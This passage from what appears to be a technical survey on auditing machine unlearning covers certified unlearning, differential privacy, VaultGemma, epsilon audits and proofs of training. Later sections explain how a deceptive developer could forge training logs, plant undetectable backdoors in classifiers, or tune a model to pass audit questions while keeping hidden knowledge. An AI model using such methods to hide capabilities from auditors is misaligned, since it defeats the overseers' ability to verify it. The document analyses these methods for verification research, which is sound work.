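Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that some reported failures of attribution are due to noise. Removing a single record changes the distribution so little that they needed hundreds of seeds before predicted and actual means agreed closely. Removing a hazardous corpus has a larger effect, which is easier to detect, but the linear approximation may be less accurate for such a large change. They also tested an intermediate case, removing a random 10 per cent of the data and using 50 seeds and networks of a few layers. Even then, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well. They also note that EK-FAC can rank effects correctly while misjudging their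 size by a large factor. An auditor who has to judge whether −2.2 is too high needs to know the size of the effect as well as its rank.

Even with a perfect prediction, the auditor would have only one released model to compare with it. Georgiev and colleagues could compare distributions because they ran each unlearning method 100 times. A single score near the middle of the predicted range could come from a method that reproduces the whole distribution, or from one that usually misses it and landed there by chance. The developer could also aim for the range by suppressing the answers until the hazard score reached −3.0.

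DM-Direct, a variant of Georgiev and colleagues' method, leaves the original model's weights unchanged and subtracts the forget set's estimated contribution from each output. The resulting outputs closely matched those of the retrained models, with KLoM scores close to zero for almost all inputs. However, anyone who obtained the weights could skip the subtraction and get the original answers back.

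## Differential privacy and certified unlearning

A predicted retrained model is only an estimate, and an auditor usually can't tell how far wrong it is. In certified unlearning, the developer adds a measured amount of random noise while unlearning, which makes it possible to prove a limit on how much the resulting model can differ from one that never saw the forget set. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which researchers introduced in 2006 to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them.

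### A limit on one record's influence

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets A and B that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results,

P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition: P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A′) ∈ S) + δ, where A and A′ are training sets that differ by one record. M(A) is the model produced by training on A, and P is the probability over the random choices made in training. S can be any set of models, such as all those that answer a certain question correctly. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, one record can make an outcome up to about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 2, up to about 7.4 times. δ is a small extra allowance for cases in which the ratio exceeds that limit. The bound describes the training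 procedure, so ε can't be assigned to a finished set of weights alone.

The usual way to train a neural network under this definition is DP-SGD, a noisy version of ordinary training:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute the gradient for each record separately.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shortening it to a maximum length C if it is longer. With C = 1, the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
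3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the weights and repeat.

After clipping, no record can change the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Every step still leaks a little information, so the developer has to track the total leakage. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives the simplest rule, which is to add up the epsilons of successive steps. Over a long training run, that total would be too large to be useful. Modern accounting methods track the whole distribution of the leakage and give a much smaller total.

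### From privacy to unlearning

Most developers train without this noise, and certified unlearning lets them seek a guarantee afterwards. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, require two inequalities to hold for every forget set F and every set S of models:

P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R(D∖F) ∈ S) + δ

P(R(D∖F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S) + δ

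Here D is the full training data, D∖F is that data without the forget set F, A is now the training procedure, and U is the unlearning procedure. R is a reference procedure that does not use F. This closely resembles differential privacy, but only the forget set needs protection, so the developer can use the retained data freely.

R could be plain retraining without F, but Koloskova and colleagues mostly use a reference that also puts the retrained model through the same noisy unlearning steps, with an empty forget set. Any damage from the noise therefore affects both models being compared. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, point out that the guarantee covers the unlearned model's closeness to the reference, not its usefulness. A procedure that replaced every weight with a random number would satisfy the guarantee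 with ε and δ both zero.

### How the noise earns the certificate

The simplest certified method clips the whole weight vector to a length C₀ and adds noise once. Koloskova and colleagues spread the noise over many steps of fine-tuning on the retained data. In their main method, each step is

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ · (clip(g_t) + λx_t) + noise

where x_t is the weight vector after t steps, g_t is the gradient on retained data, clipped to length C₁, γ is the learning rate, and λ sets a weight decay that pulls all the weights towards zero.

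To see why this works, consider two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original model and one from a model retrained without F. After clipping, both starting vectors have length at most C₀, so they are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs use the same retained data, and clipping prevents any single step from pushing them more than 2γC₁ further apart. Weight decay reduces the distance between them, and the noise masks what remains. Once the noise is large compared with that distance, nobody can confidently tell from the final weights which model the run started from.

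Without weight decay, T steps earn the certificate if the noise on each weight has variance

σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best number of steps is 200, and the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of about 29 per weight. Adding all the noise at once would require a standard deviation of about 194. Both figures are larger than the length of the model's entire weight vector, which is at most 20. Weight decay and tighter accounting reduce the noise substantially, and one published run used a standard deviation of 0.25. Over 20,000 weights, even that produces a noise vector with a length of about 35.

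The formula does not include the size of the forget set. The proof allows for the two starting models being as far apart as clipping permits, so deleting one document requires as much noise as deleting thousands.

### What it costs in accuracy

The experiments used two very small networks, one with about 4,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits and one with 20,000 that sorted small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark into ten classes. Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, retraining from scratch took 30 passes through the data to reach 50 per cent accuracy, and the method described above took 23. To reach 40 per cent, retraining took 18 passes and the method took 10. The saving was moderate and shrank as the target rose.

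In the run they describe in most detail, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost nothing, and ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data then overtook retraining within about one pass. They conclude that the noisy steps had left useful information in the model, but their settings make this doubtful. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, weight decay halves the weights at every step, so after 30 steps the original weights' contribution has shrunk to about a billionth of its initial size. The advantage over retraining may come more from the noise being a convenient starting point for training than from anything the model remembered.

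Dolgova and Stich give a general reason to expect this. The proof behind this kind of certificate holds for any starting model, including one with random weights. If ε = 1 and noisy fine-tuning from the trained model misses its accuracy target 5 per cent of the time, then the same fine-tuning from random weights misses it with probability at most about 14 per cent plus 2δ. Fine-tuning from random weights is training from scratch. The certificate therefore can't guarantee a good model in far fewer steps than retraining needs, because retraining would then be that fast too.

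Koloskova and colleagues also applied the method to a somewhat more modern network, a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20, and 300 further steps of fine-tuning did not restore it. The problem is worse in larger models. If every weight receives noise of the same size, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is about 590 times longer for a model with 7 billion weights than for one with 20,000. The researchers name this dependence on size as a limitation of their method.

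As a remedy, Dolgova and Stich propose adding noise to one block of the weights at a time, which greatly reduces the collapse in their image experiments. They also replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the trained and retrained models. The certificate then depends on that estimate being right, and the most direct way to check it is to retrain.

Another way around the problem is to freeze most of the network. Koloskova and colleagues took an image model already trained on public data, replaced its last layer with a small three-layer network, and trained and unlearned only the new part. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part was not trained on the forget set. On CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with 100 classes, their method reached 60 per cent accuracy after 32 passes, compared with 34 per cent for retraining. The method can't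 remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining, because that knowledge is in the frozen part.

### Matching the noise to the deletion

A worst-case proof adds as much noise for a record that hardly affected the model as for one that changed it a great deal. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, measure how much the record to be deleted actually moved the weights. At training step k, with step size η, this sensitivity is

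Δ_k = η · ‖∇ℓ(θ_k; z)‖

which is the length of the push that record z gave to the weights θ_k. Let N be the sum of these pushes over the whole of training. In the basic case, where training itself adds no noise, K unlearning steps earn the certificate if each uses noise of size

σ = N / (μ · √(2ηK))

The number μ comes from Gaussian differential privacy, a form of accounting that compares the auditor's task to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The target ε and δ determine μ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, μ is about 0.27, so the two curves overlap almost entirely.

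Benarroch and colleagues tested a version for noisy training on a linear model with 1,537 parameters that estimates distances in photographs. They trained it for 800 steps on features from a frozen network, using 38,400 image patches. Unlearning took another 80 steps. At ε = 1, the noise for an individual patch was smaller than the uniform level by a median factor of 11. At a stricter ε of 0.1, the typical error after deletion was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the patches they examined, compared with 4.5 metres with uniform noise.

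The proof assumes that an ordinary training step never moves two models further apart. That holds for smooth convex losses, which have a single valley, but not for neural networks in general. When training is noisy, the full result covers only ridge regression, a form of linear regression. Benarroch and colleagues call the extension to deep models the main open obstacle. The saving would also be smallest for a corpus from which the model learned a great deal, which is where a safety team most wants it. The sensitivity for a group of records is the length of their combined gradient, so removing such a corpus would require a great deal of noise.

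Some certified methods replace the fine-tuning with a single Newton step, which corrects the weights using the influence-function formula, and then add noise to cover the error. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a developer who no longer has the training data and uses a similar dataset instead. The required noise depends on how different the two datasets are. In practice, the developer has to estimate that difference from the model, and Basaran and colleagues accept that this may weaken the guarantee. Their proof also assumes a strongly convex loss. Even in a linear model, the approach is fragile if training stops early. Benarroch and colleagues found that an older Newton-step method gave an ε of about 4,000 after 1,000 training steps, which is too large to provide a meaningful guarantee, and became competitive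 only after 5,000 steps.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues protect the data before training instead of adding noise to the weights. The developer trains a first model on an anonymised copy of the data, then fine-tunes it on the originals for everyday use. When someone asks for deletion, the developer goes back to the first model and fine-tunes it on only the retained originals. This works with any kind of model and suits personal data well. However, one of its two versions shuffles identifying details among similar records, which would leave a hazardous protocol described in a paper unchanged.

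### What a valid certificate would buy

Suppose nevertheless that somebody produced a valid certificate for a large language model. It would cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, meaning that no computation on the released model can weaken the bound, and certified unlearning inherits this property. Fine-tuning, jailbreaks, searches through the activations and any combination of them are all computations on the released weights. For any such attack,

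P(success on the unlearned model) ≤ e^ε · P(success on the reference) + δ

If ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and an attack succeeds against the reference model 10 per cent of the time, it can succeed against the unlearned model at most about 17.5 per cent of the time (1.65 × 10 + 1), however much computing power it uses.

The bound also applies to relearning tests, in which an auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model to see whether the knowledge returns. The unlearned model and the reference are compared after the same fine-tuning, so any knowledge the fine-tuning itself teaches is available to both, and only an advantage left over from the original training counts as a failure to unlearn.

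The guarantee assumes that the attacker has nothing else that depends on the forget set's place in training, such as a copy of the original model, so it doesn't cover attacks that compare a model before and after deletion. Its probabilities are taken over the random choices in the whole procedure and don't describe one particular set of weights. δ also has to be tiny, because even a 1 per cent chance of complete failure is high for a published model. A procedure that released the original model unchanged one time in a hundred, and a perfect reference otherwise, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

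The second inequality in the definition sets a lower bound on the attack's success rate. Suppose the retained data contain enough about the hazardous subject that an attack succeeds against the reference 80 per cent of the time. With the same ε and δ, the attack must then succeed against the unlearned model at least (80 − 1)/1.65, or about 48, per cent of the time, so the certificate proves that much of the capability remains.

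### Why protecting each record does not protect against a subject

Sosnin and colleagues note that training with differential privacy from the start guarantees a form of unlearning without any later work, though it often reduces performance too much. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so a model trained this way could still learn dangerous material from a subject such as virology, which is spread over thousands of records.

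The rule for groups is that an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes, for k records,

(kε, k · e^{kε} · δ)

The forget corpus for WMDP's biology questions has 24,453 documents. Suppose a developer achieved ε = 0.001 for each document, which is far stricter than anyone manages in practice. For the whole corpus of k documents, kε would be 24.5, and e^24.5 is about 4 × 10¹⁰. The guarantee would still hold if an attack had a one in 40 billion chance of succeeding against a model trained without the corpus and was certain to succeed against a model trained with it. To bring ε for the whole corpus down to 0.5, the developer would need about 0.00002 per document. Koloskova and colleagues calculate that the noise in DP-SGD must grow at least in proportion to k, so it would be more than 24,000 times as large as for a single document. They saw the effect on a much smaller scale in the CIFAR-100 experiment,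 where DP-SGD with group privacy never passed 20 per cent accuracy, even with ε relaxed from 1 to 50.

A certificate for the whole forget set avoids the multiplication because it treats all 24,453 documents as a single deletion. This is the main advantage of certified unlearning over private training for this purpose. However, the reference model still learns whatever can be learned from the retained data, and the unlearned model has to stay close to it.

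*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) discusses a proposal to make the secret the unit of protection, instead of the record or the person, because a secret may appear in several people's texts. The equivalent here would be to protect each hazardous fact wherever it occurs. That would require a complete list of hazardous texts, which developers lack, and a developer who had one could leave those texts out of the training data.

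### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025, is the largest open language model trained with differential privacy throughout. The VaultGemma Team (2025, *VaultGemma*) trained it on the 13-trillion-token data mixture behind Google's Gemma 2 models. Each of the 100,000 training steps averaged gradients over about 518,000 sequences, because large batches dilute the noise that differential privacy adds. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

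No larger successor seems to have followed. Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, still presented the same 1-billion-parameter model in July 2026. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a conference talk by one of the model's developers, covers private fine-tuning.

The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than most scientific papers. A long document fills several sequences, and several short documents may share one sequence. The mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it will generally be able to provide the fact if many sequences contain relevant information.

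Under the group rule, the protection weakens quickly as the number of sequences grows. The factor is e⁴, or about 55, for two sequences. For ten it is about 485 million, and the δ term has grown to 0.53. At eleven sequences the δ term exceeds 1 and the rule no longer guarantees anything, so it would not cover a protocol that appears in a dozen papers.

The model's scores fit this account. The VaultGemma Team compare it with Gemma 3 1B, which had no privacy protection, and with GPT-2, a model from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scores the factual accuracy of text that the three models wrote on various topics. The results, in per cent, were:

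| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Factual accuracy, topics in AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy, topics in science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, where many answers probably depend on facts that few texts mention. It came much closer to Gemma 3's accuracy on broad topics. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in design and training recipe. Still, VaultGemma clearly learned a good deal of general science despite its strong formal privacy guarantee for each sequence.

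The results of tests for memorised text depend on repetition in the same way. The VaultGemma Team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model showed some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, objected that most passages in a random sample occur only once, and that models rarely memorise such passages. They used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, and the larger Gemma 2 2B, which had no privacy protection, completed 10.9 per cent. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 per cent.

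This does not contradict the guarantee, which allows a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for five copies. VaultGemma's training data, which Google has not published, also may not have included these passages, and some of the completions may have been predictable without memorizing the text.

The group rule describes the worst case, so knowledge may not leak even when the bound is useless. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times, in the fine-tuning data of four small models. For two of the models, ordinary fine-tuning let an attacker who knew the preceding text extract at least half of the items that occurred ten times. After DP-SGD with ε = 5, the same attacks extracted none of the items, even those that occurred 50 times, for which the group rule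 allows a factor of e²⁵⁰.

Expecting the same for hazardous knowledge would be unwise. An email address is an arbitrary string that a model can't guess from other text, but the steps of a laboratory method follow partly from general chemistry and biology, and different authors describe them in different words. Private training is meant to preserve such shared patterns while hiding the details of individual records.

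### Testing a claimed epsilon

An auditor can check a claimed ε by attacking the procedure. Take a membership inference test, and let S be the set of models for which the test concludes that a record was in the training data. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that verdict when the record was there, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is its probability when the record was not. The definition of differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges to

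ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If a test correctly identifies 20 per cent of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and δ is 0, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. A developer who claimed ε = 2 has made a mistake in the proof, the code or the accounting.

The auditor can only estimate the two rates, so the real bound is looser. Suppose 1,000 trials of each kind gave 200 true positives and 10 false positives. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 17.6 to 22.6 per cent for the first rate and from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent for the second. Taking the low end of the first and the high end of the second, ε is at least 2.3, which only just refutes the claim. Even a perfect test with no false positives in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 0.3 per cent, so it can't show an ε above roughly 5.8. In the strictest form of audit, every trial is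 a separate training run, so running this many is infeasible for a large language model.

The same calculation works for certified unlearning, with any attack in place of the membership test. Suppose a developer claims ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and a relearning test recovers the knowledge from 40 per cent of unlearned models and 10 per cent of reference models. Then ε is at least ln(0.39/0.10), or about 1.4, so the certificate is wrong.

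An audit cannot establish a claimed ε, because the bound has to hold for every possible attack and the auditor has tried only some. Noor and colleagues' attacks extracted nothing from the models trained with DP-SGD, which is consistent with an ε of 5 but could also occur if ε were much larger and the attacks were weak. Sosnin and colleagues note that audits of private training have often found a gap between what attackers achieve and what the guarantee permits. Part of this gap may come from overly cautious proofs and part from weak attacks, and the audit alone does not separate the two. Confidence in the upper bound has to come from the proof and from evidence that the developer clipped the gradients and added the noise.

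## Proof of procedure and the limits of testing a finished model

An outsider who receives only the finished weights can't check that the developer followed a certified procedure, because very different procedures can lead to the same weights.

### The forging argument

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that even a complete training log may not settle the matter. The log lists the weights before every training step and the batch of examples used in it. To check a step, a verifier recomputes

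w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (average gradient over the batch)

where w_t is the weights at step t and η is the step size. The verifier accepts the step if the result is within a tolerance τ of the weights in the log. Some tolerance is usually necessary because hardware rounding makes repeated calculations differ slightly.

Suppose a batch contains a record that the developer has promised to delete. The update depends only on the batch's average gradient, and other batches may have nearly the same average. The developer can look for such a batch among the remaining data and write it into the log in place of the real one. After doing this for every step that used the record, the developer has a log that passes the check and omits the record, even though the weights have not changed. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

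Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If σ² is the total variance of the update from one example and b is the batch size, the chance that a batch's update lies more than τ from the expected update is at most

σ² / (bτ²)

With σ²/τ² equal to 10 and batches of 1,000, that chance is at most 1 per cent. Two independent batches are then within 2τ of each other at least 98 per cent of the time. As the batches grow, this probability approaches 1 for any fixed tolerance, even if the two datasets share no records.

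Thudi and colleagues conclude that the weights alone cannot prove what a developer deleted, since the same weights count as both unlearned and not unlearned. A developer can prove only that it ran a particular procedure. They apply this to certified unlearning too, where someone must still verify that the developer used the certified algorithm.

The theorem assumes that both datasets are random draws from the same distribution. That is reasonable when one record is missing, but less so when a developer claims to have deleted a whole subject, because the remaining data would then have a different distribution. The argument also concerns where the weights could have come from, not what they contain.

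### How practical forging is

Thudi and colleagues forged training steps for LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with errors of about 10⁻⁶. Whether a verifier would notice depends on the size of the errors that arise when a genuine step is repeated. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured these in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). For a LeNet trained on the same images, repeating a step on the same graphics card changed the resulting weights by about 10⁻⁸, so the forgery would stand out. Repeating it on a different card gave an error of about 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁶ with settings meant to make the calculation deterministic. With an error of 10⁻⁶, the forgery could pass as rounding error. A verifier who set a strict tolerance based on one card might also reject an honest developer who had trained on another.

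Suliman and colleagues tested existing forging attacks on small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. When the attacks had to replace every example in a batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times as large as honest ones at standard precision, and about 100 times as large in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was much easier, and in bfloat16 the error was sometimes no larger than an honest one. But a forger has to replace the example every time it occurs in training, and the attacks did badly when the model's loss on it was high, as it often is early in training.

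Suliman and colleagues also describe a stricter position from Baluta and colleagues, who hold that a verifier with the original hardware, software and random seeds should accept no error, and that existing attacks cannot produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues think this is unrealistic as a general rule because the original hardware is often unavailable.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question mathematically. They ask how much of the space of possible data would give nearly the same gradient as the deleted record. Under mild conditions, the volume of that region shrinks at least as fast as

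τ^((d−r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r counts directions in which the gradient hardly varies. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of ten billion. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which a verifier could detect with statistical tests.

These results suggest that forging is difficult for a typical isolated record, but hazardous knowledge is often less isolated. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that forging becomes highly effective when the training data contain a "gradient replica" of the deleted record, such as a duplicate. A second paper on the same protocol might be close to a gradient replica, and a statistical test would find nothing unusual about it.

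The dispute is also only about verifiers who have the full log. Someone who downloads a published model has no intermediate steps to recompute.

### What a cryptographic proof establishes

Cryptography can replace trust in the log. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a system for a developer who may be dishonest. It uses SNARKs, short proofs that a computation gave a stated result, which take much less work to check than the computation itself. The system works as follows:

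1. The developer commits to the training data by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a record.
2. The developer proves that the agreed training procedure, run on those data, produced a particular model.
3. After a deletion request, the developer proves that the agreed unlearning procedure turned that model into the new one.
4. The developer proves that the deleted record is absent from the new dataset. A chain of hashes prevents its return in later updates.

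The developer would have to break the underlying cryptography to pass verification with a false claim. But the system does not stop the developer from adding the same text again under a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues set this problem aside because an honest user might submit an identical record.

Proving that the arithmetic was correct does not by itself prevent forging. If the developer may choose the batches, it can choose ones that imitate the deleted record and then prove, truthfully, that it trained on them. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore use a verifiable random function to pick the batches. Random selection doesn't help against gradient replicas, so the team also requires the developer to prove how similar each example's update is to the deleted record's. The verifier can then investigate suspiciously close matches.

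### Costs and model sizes

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system on regression models and simple neural networks. Later work reaches larger models mostly by proving less. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) proves that a phone or similar device made a single edit, setting certain weights to zero and adjusting others by a fixed formula. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out training and proves a finished model's score on a text. It also cites the computation required by Kaizen, an earlier system that proves every training step.

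| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | each step of full training | VGG-11, an image classifier | about 15 minutes per step |
| ZK-APEX | one unlearning edit | a vision transformer | about 2 hours |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | each step of limited fine-tuning | a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | a finished model's score | language models of up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds at the largest size |

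Proving that a large language model was pretrained without a hazardous corpus is far out of reach. VaultGemma's pretraining took 100,000 steps, and at Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take nearly three years even for the small image classifier. Maheri and colleagues say their own method is more than ten million times faster than verification by retraining, which implies that retraining would take over 2,000 years.

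Proofs of fine-tuning are more promising, because most unlearning of language models is fine-tuning. At 17 seconds a step, proving 1,000 steps would take under five hours. The method, like *VeriLoRA* (2025), applies to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It doesn't directly fit RMU, which changes some of the original weights.

For some public models, an auditor could check the unlearning procedure without cryptography. For example, they could repeat the unlearning of Zephyr-7B with RMU's public code and data and compare the result with the published weights, allowing for rounding error.

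zkLLMPoT uses proofs differently, to give the auditor a test score they can trust. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test or substitute another model. The score is still as ambiguous as any other test score. The 131-second figure comes from benchmarks of the main operations, so a complete proof may take longer.

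### Trusted hardware

A developer can also run the procedure inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the environment and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

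*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built on Intel's SGX. The system divides the data among several small models, so deleting a record requires retraining only the models that record affected. The hardware certifies the original training, the retraining and the later predictions. It covers the predictions because a dishonest service could otherwise retrain one model for the auditor and keep answering users with the old one. Memory was a severe limit. The widely used version of SGX gave applications about 94 megabytes, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

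Newer hardware has largely removed that limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that extends the protected area to graphics processors and the links between them. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports a slowdown of less than 7 per cent when running an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none at 70 billion. These figures are for answering prompts, and the slowdown may be larger for training.

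For developers with older graphics processors, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that a trusted processor generate the noise and update the model during differentially private training, while an untrusted graphics processor computes the gradients. The trusted processor checks a random sample of the graphics processor's results by recomputing them. If it checked 1 per cent of the steps, a developer who cheated on 500 steps would escape detection less than 1 per cent of the time, but one who cheated on a single step would escape 99 per cent of the time.

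Secure hardware takes much less computation than cryptographic proof, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, designers have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attacks for speed. That is a serious weakness if the developer under audit owns the data centre.

### A correct procedure with the wrong forget set

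Even conclusive proof that a developer retrained a model without any of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set would not show that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge in them. A preprint that differs from one of those papers by only a comma has a different hash and could remain in the training data. So could a thesis that explains the same method. The proof would be equally valid if the forget set contained nothing hazardous.

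The proof is also valid whether or not the unlearning method works. One of the three methods that Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented raises the loss on the deleted data, much as gradient ascent does. A developer could prove that it had run this method correctly and still release a model whose weights contained the knowledge.

In principle, a commitment to the training data could help with coverage. An auditor could ask for proof that a published screening program had examined every document and that the developer had excluded everything the program flagged. The result would still depend on what the program missed.

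### Models that agree on every question

Without proof of the procedure, an auditor has to judge the finished model by testing it. Suppose model A lacks the hazardous knowledge, and model B gives the same answers as A to every question in the audit but reveals the knowledge in response to some other prompt. An audit based only on those answers must pass both models or fail both, so if it passes every model that lacks the knowledge, it also passes B.

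Asking more questions narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and any feasible audit leaves almost all of them untried. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* limits the argument to auditors who see only outputs, have no retrained model for comparison and must allow for every possible model. Access to the weights, knowledge of how the developer trained the model or a restriction to certain unlearning methods could make certification possible. The paper also leaves open what an auditor could achieve by choosing questions at random or in response to earlier answers.

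*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) reports that image classifiers passed output-based checks even though they had not unlearned the data in question.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a stronger limit for dishonestly built classifiers. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. If secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers widely believe, a developer can plant a backdoor in any classifier. An auditor without the key cannot feasibly find any input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ, even by querying both and choosing each query based on earlier answers.

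Having the weights and the training data may not be enough for an auditor to detect a backdoor. For models built on random Fourier features, in which training adjusts only the connections from a layer of random functions, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. A similar result for simple networks with random weights in the first layer assumes that a different statistical problem is hard.

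The theorem about questioning implies that no efficient audit of outputs can guarantee that a dishonestly built model has no hidden behaviour. The theorem about weights is narrower, because it covers much simpler models than a language model and the hidden behaviour is a changed classification, not a store of facts. If the hardness assumptions hold, it rules out a test of finished weights that is guaranteed to work on every kind of model. It doesn't prove that a developer could hide a laboratory protocol in a language model from someone who can inspect and fine-tune the weights.

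In the random Fourier features construction, the dishonest developer runs the real training algorithm on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training that let the developer choose those numbers would therefore be valid for the backdoored model. An auditor worried about deception needs proof of where the random numbers came from, as well as proof of the data and the arithmetic.

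### Mistaken and deceptive developers

An honest developer can still be wrong about whether the knowledge was removed. The forget set may be incomplete, the method may only suppress the knowledge, or a bug may have left out the noise. But an honest developer doesn't forge logs or plant backdoors, so its ordinary records are good evidence of what it did.

The finite-query argument is also weaker when the developer is honest, because nobody arranged for the remaining knowledge to avoid the auditor's questions. If 10,000 questions drawn at random from a large pool reveal nothing, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of the questions in the pool would reveal anything. The auditor learns little from this about prompts unlike those in the pool, which a determined attacker would also try. Yang and Yeung likewise restrict their screen to models that unlearning methods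 produced without regard to the test.

If the developer may be deceptive, test answers that reveal no hazardous knowledge give much weaker assurance, because the developer could have built the model to pass. The auditor then needs proof that covers the whole process from the original training data to the released model. If the weights are published, anyone can easily check that they match the proof by computing the file's hash and comparing it with the one in the proof. A hosted service would have to keep proving which model it was running.

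A developer can also mislead an auditor unintentionally. Suppose a team tries 50 unlearning settings and publishes the model with the best audit score. This favours models whose remaining knowledge the audit questions happen to miss. The auditor can prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the developer has committed to the weights, as in the protocol of Liang and colleagues. This requires no cryptographic proof if the developer is willing to hand over the weights before seeing the questions.

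## Evidence from inside the network

An auditor who has the model's weights can search its activations for a fact as well as ask the model about it. Unlearning may have changed only the last layers, which turn activations into words, and left the fact readable in earlier layers.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, also called blocks. At each token, every block reads a vector called the residual stream and adds its own output to it:

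h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + block_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

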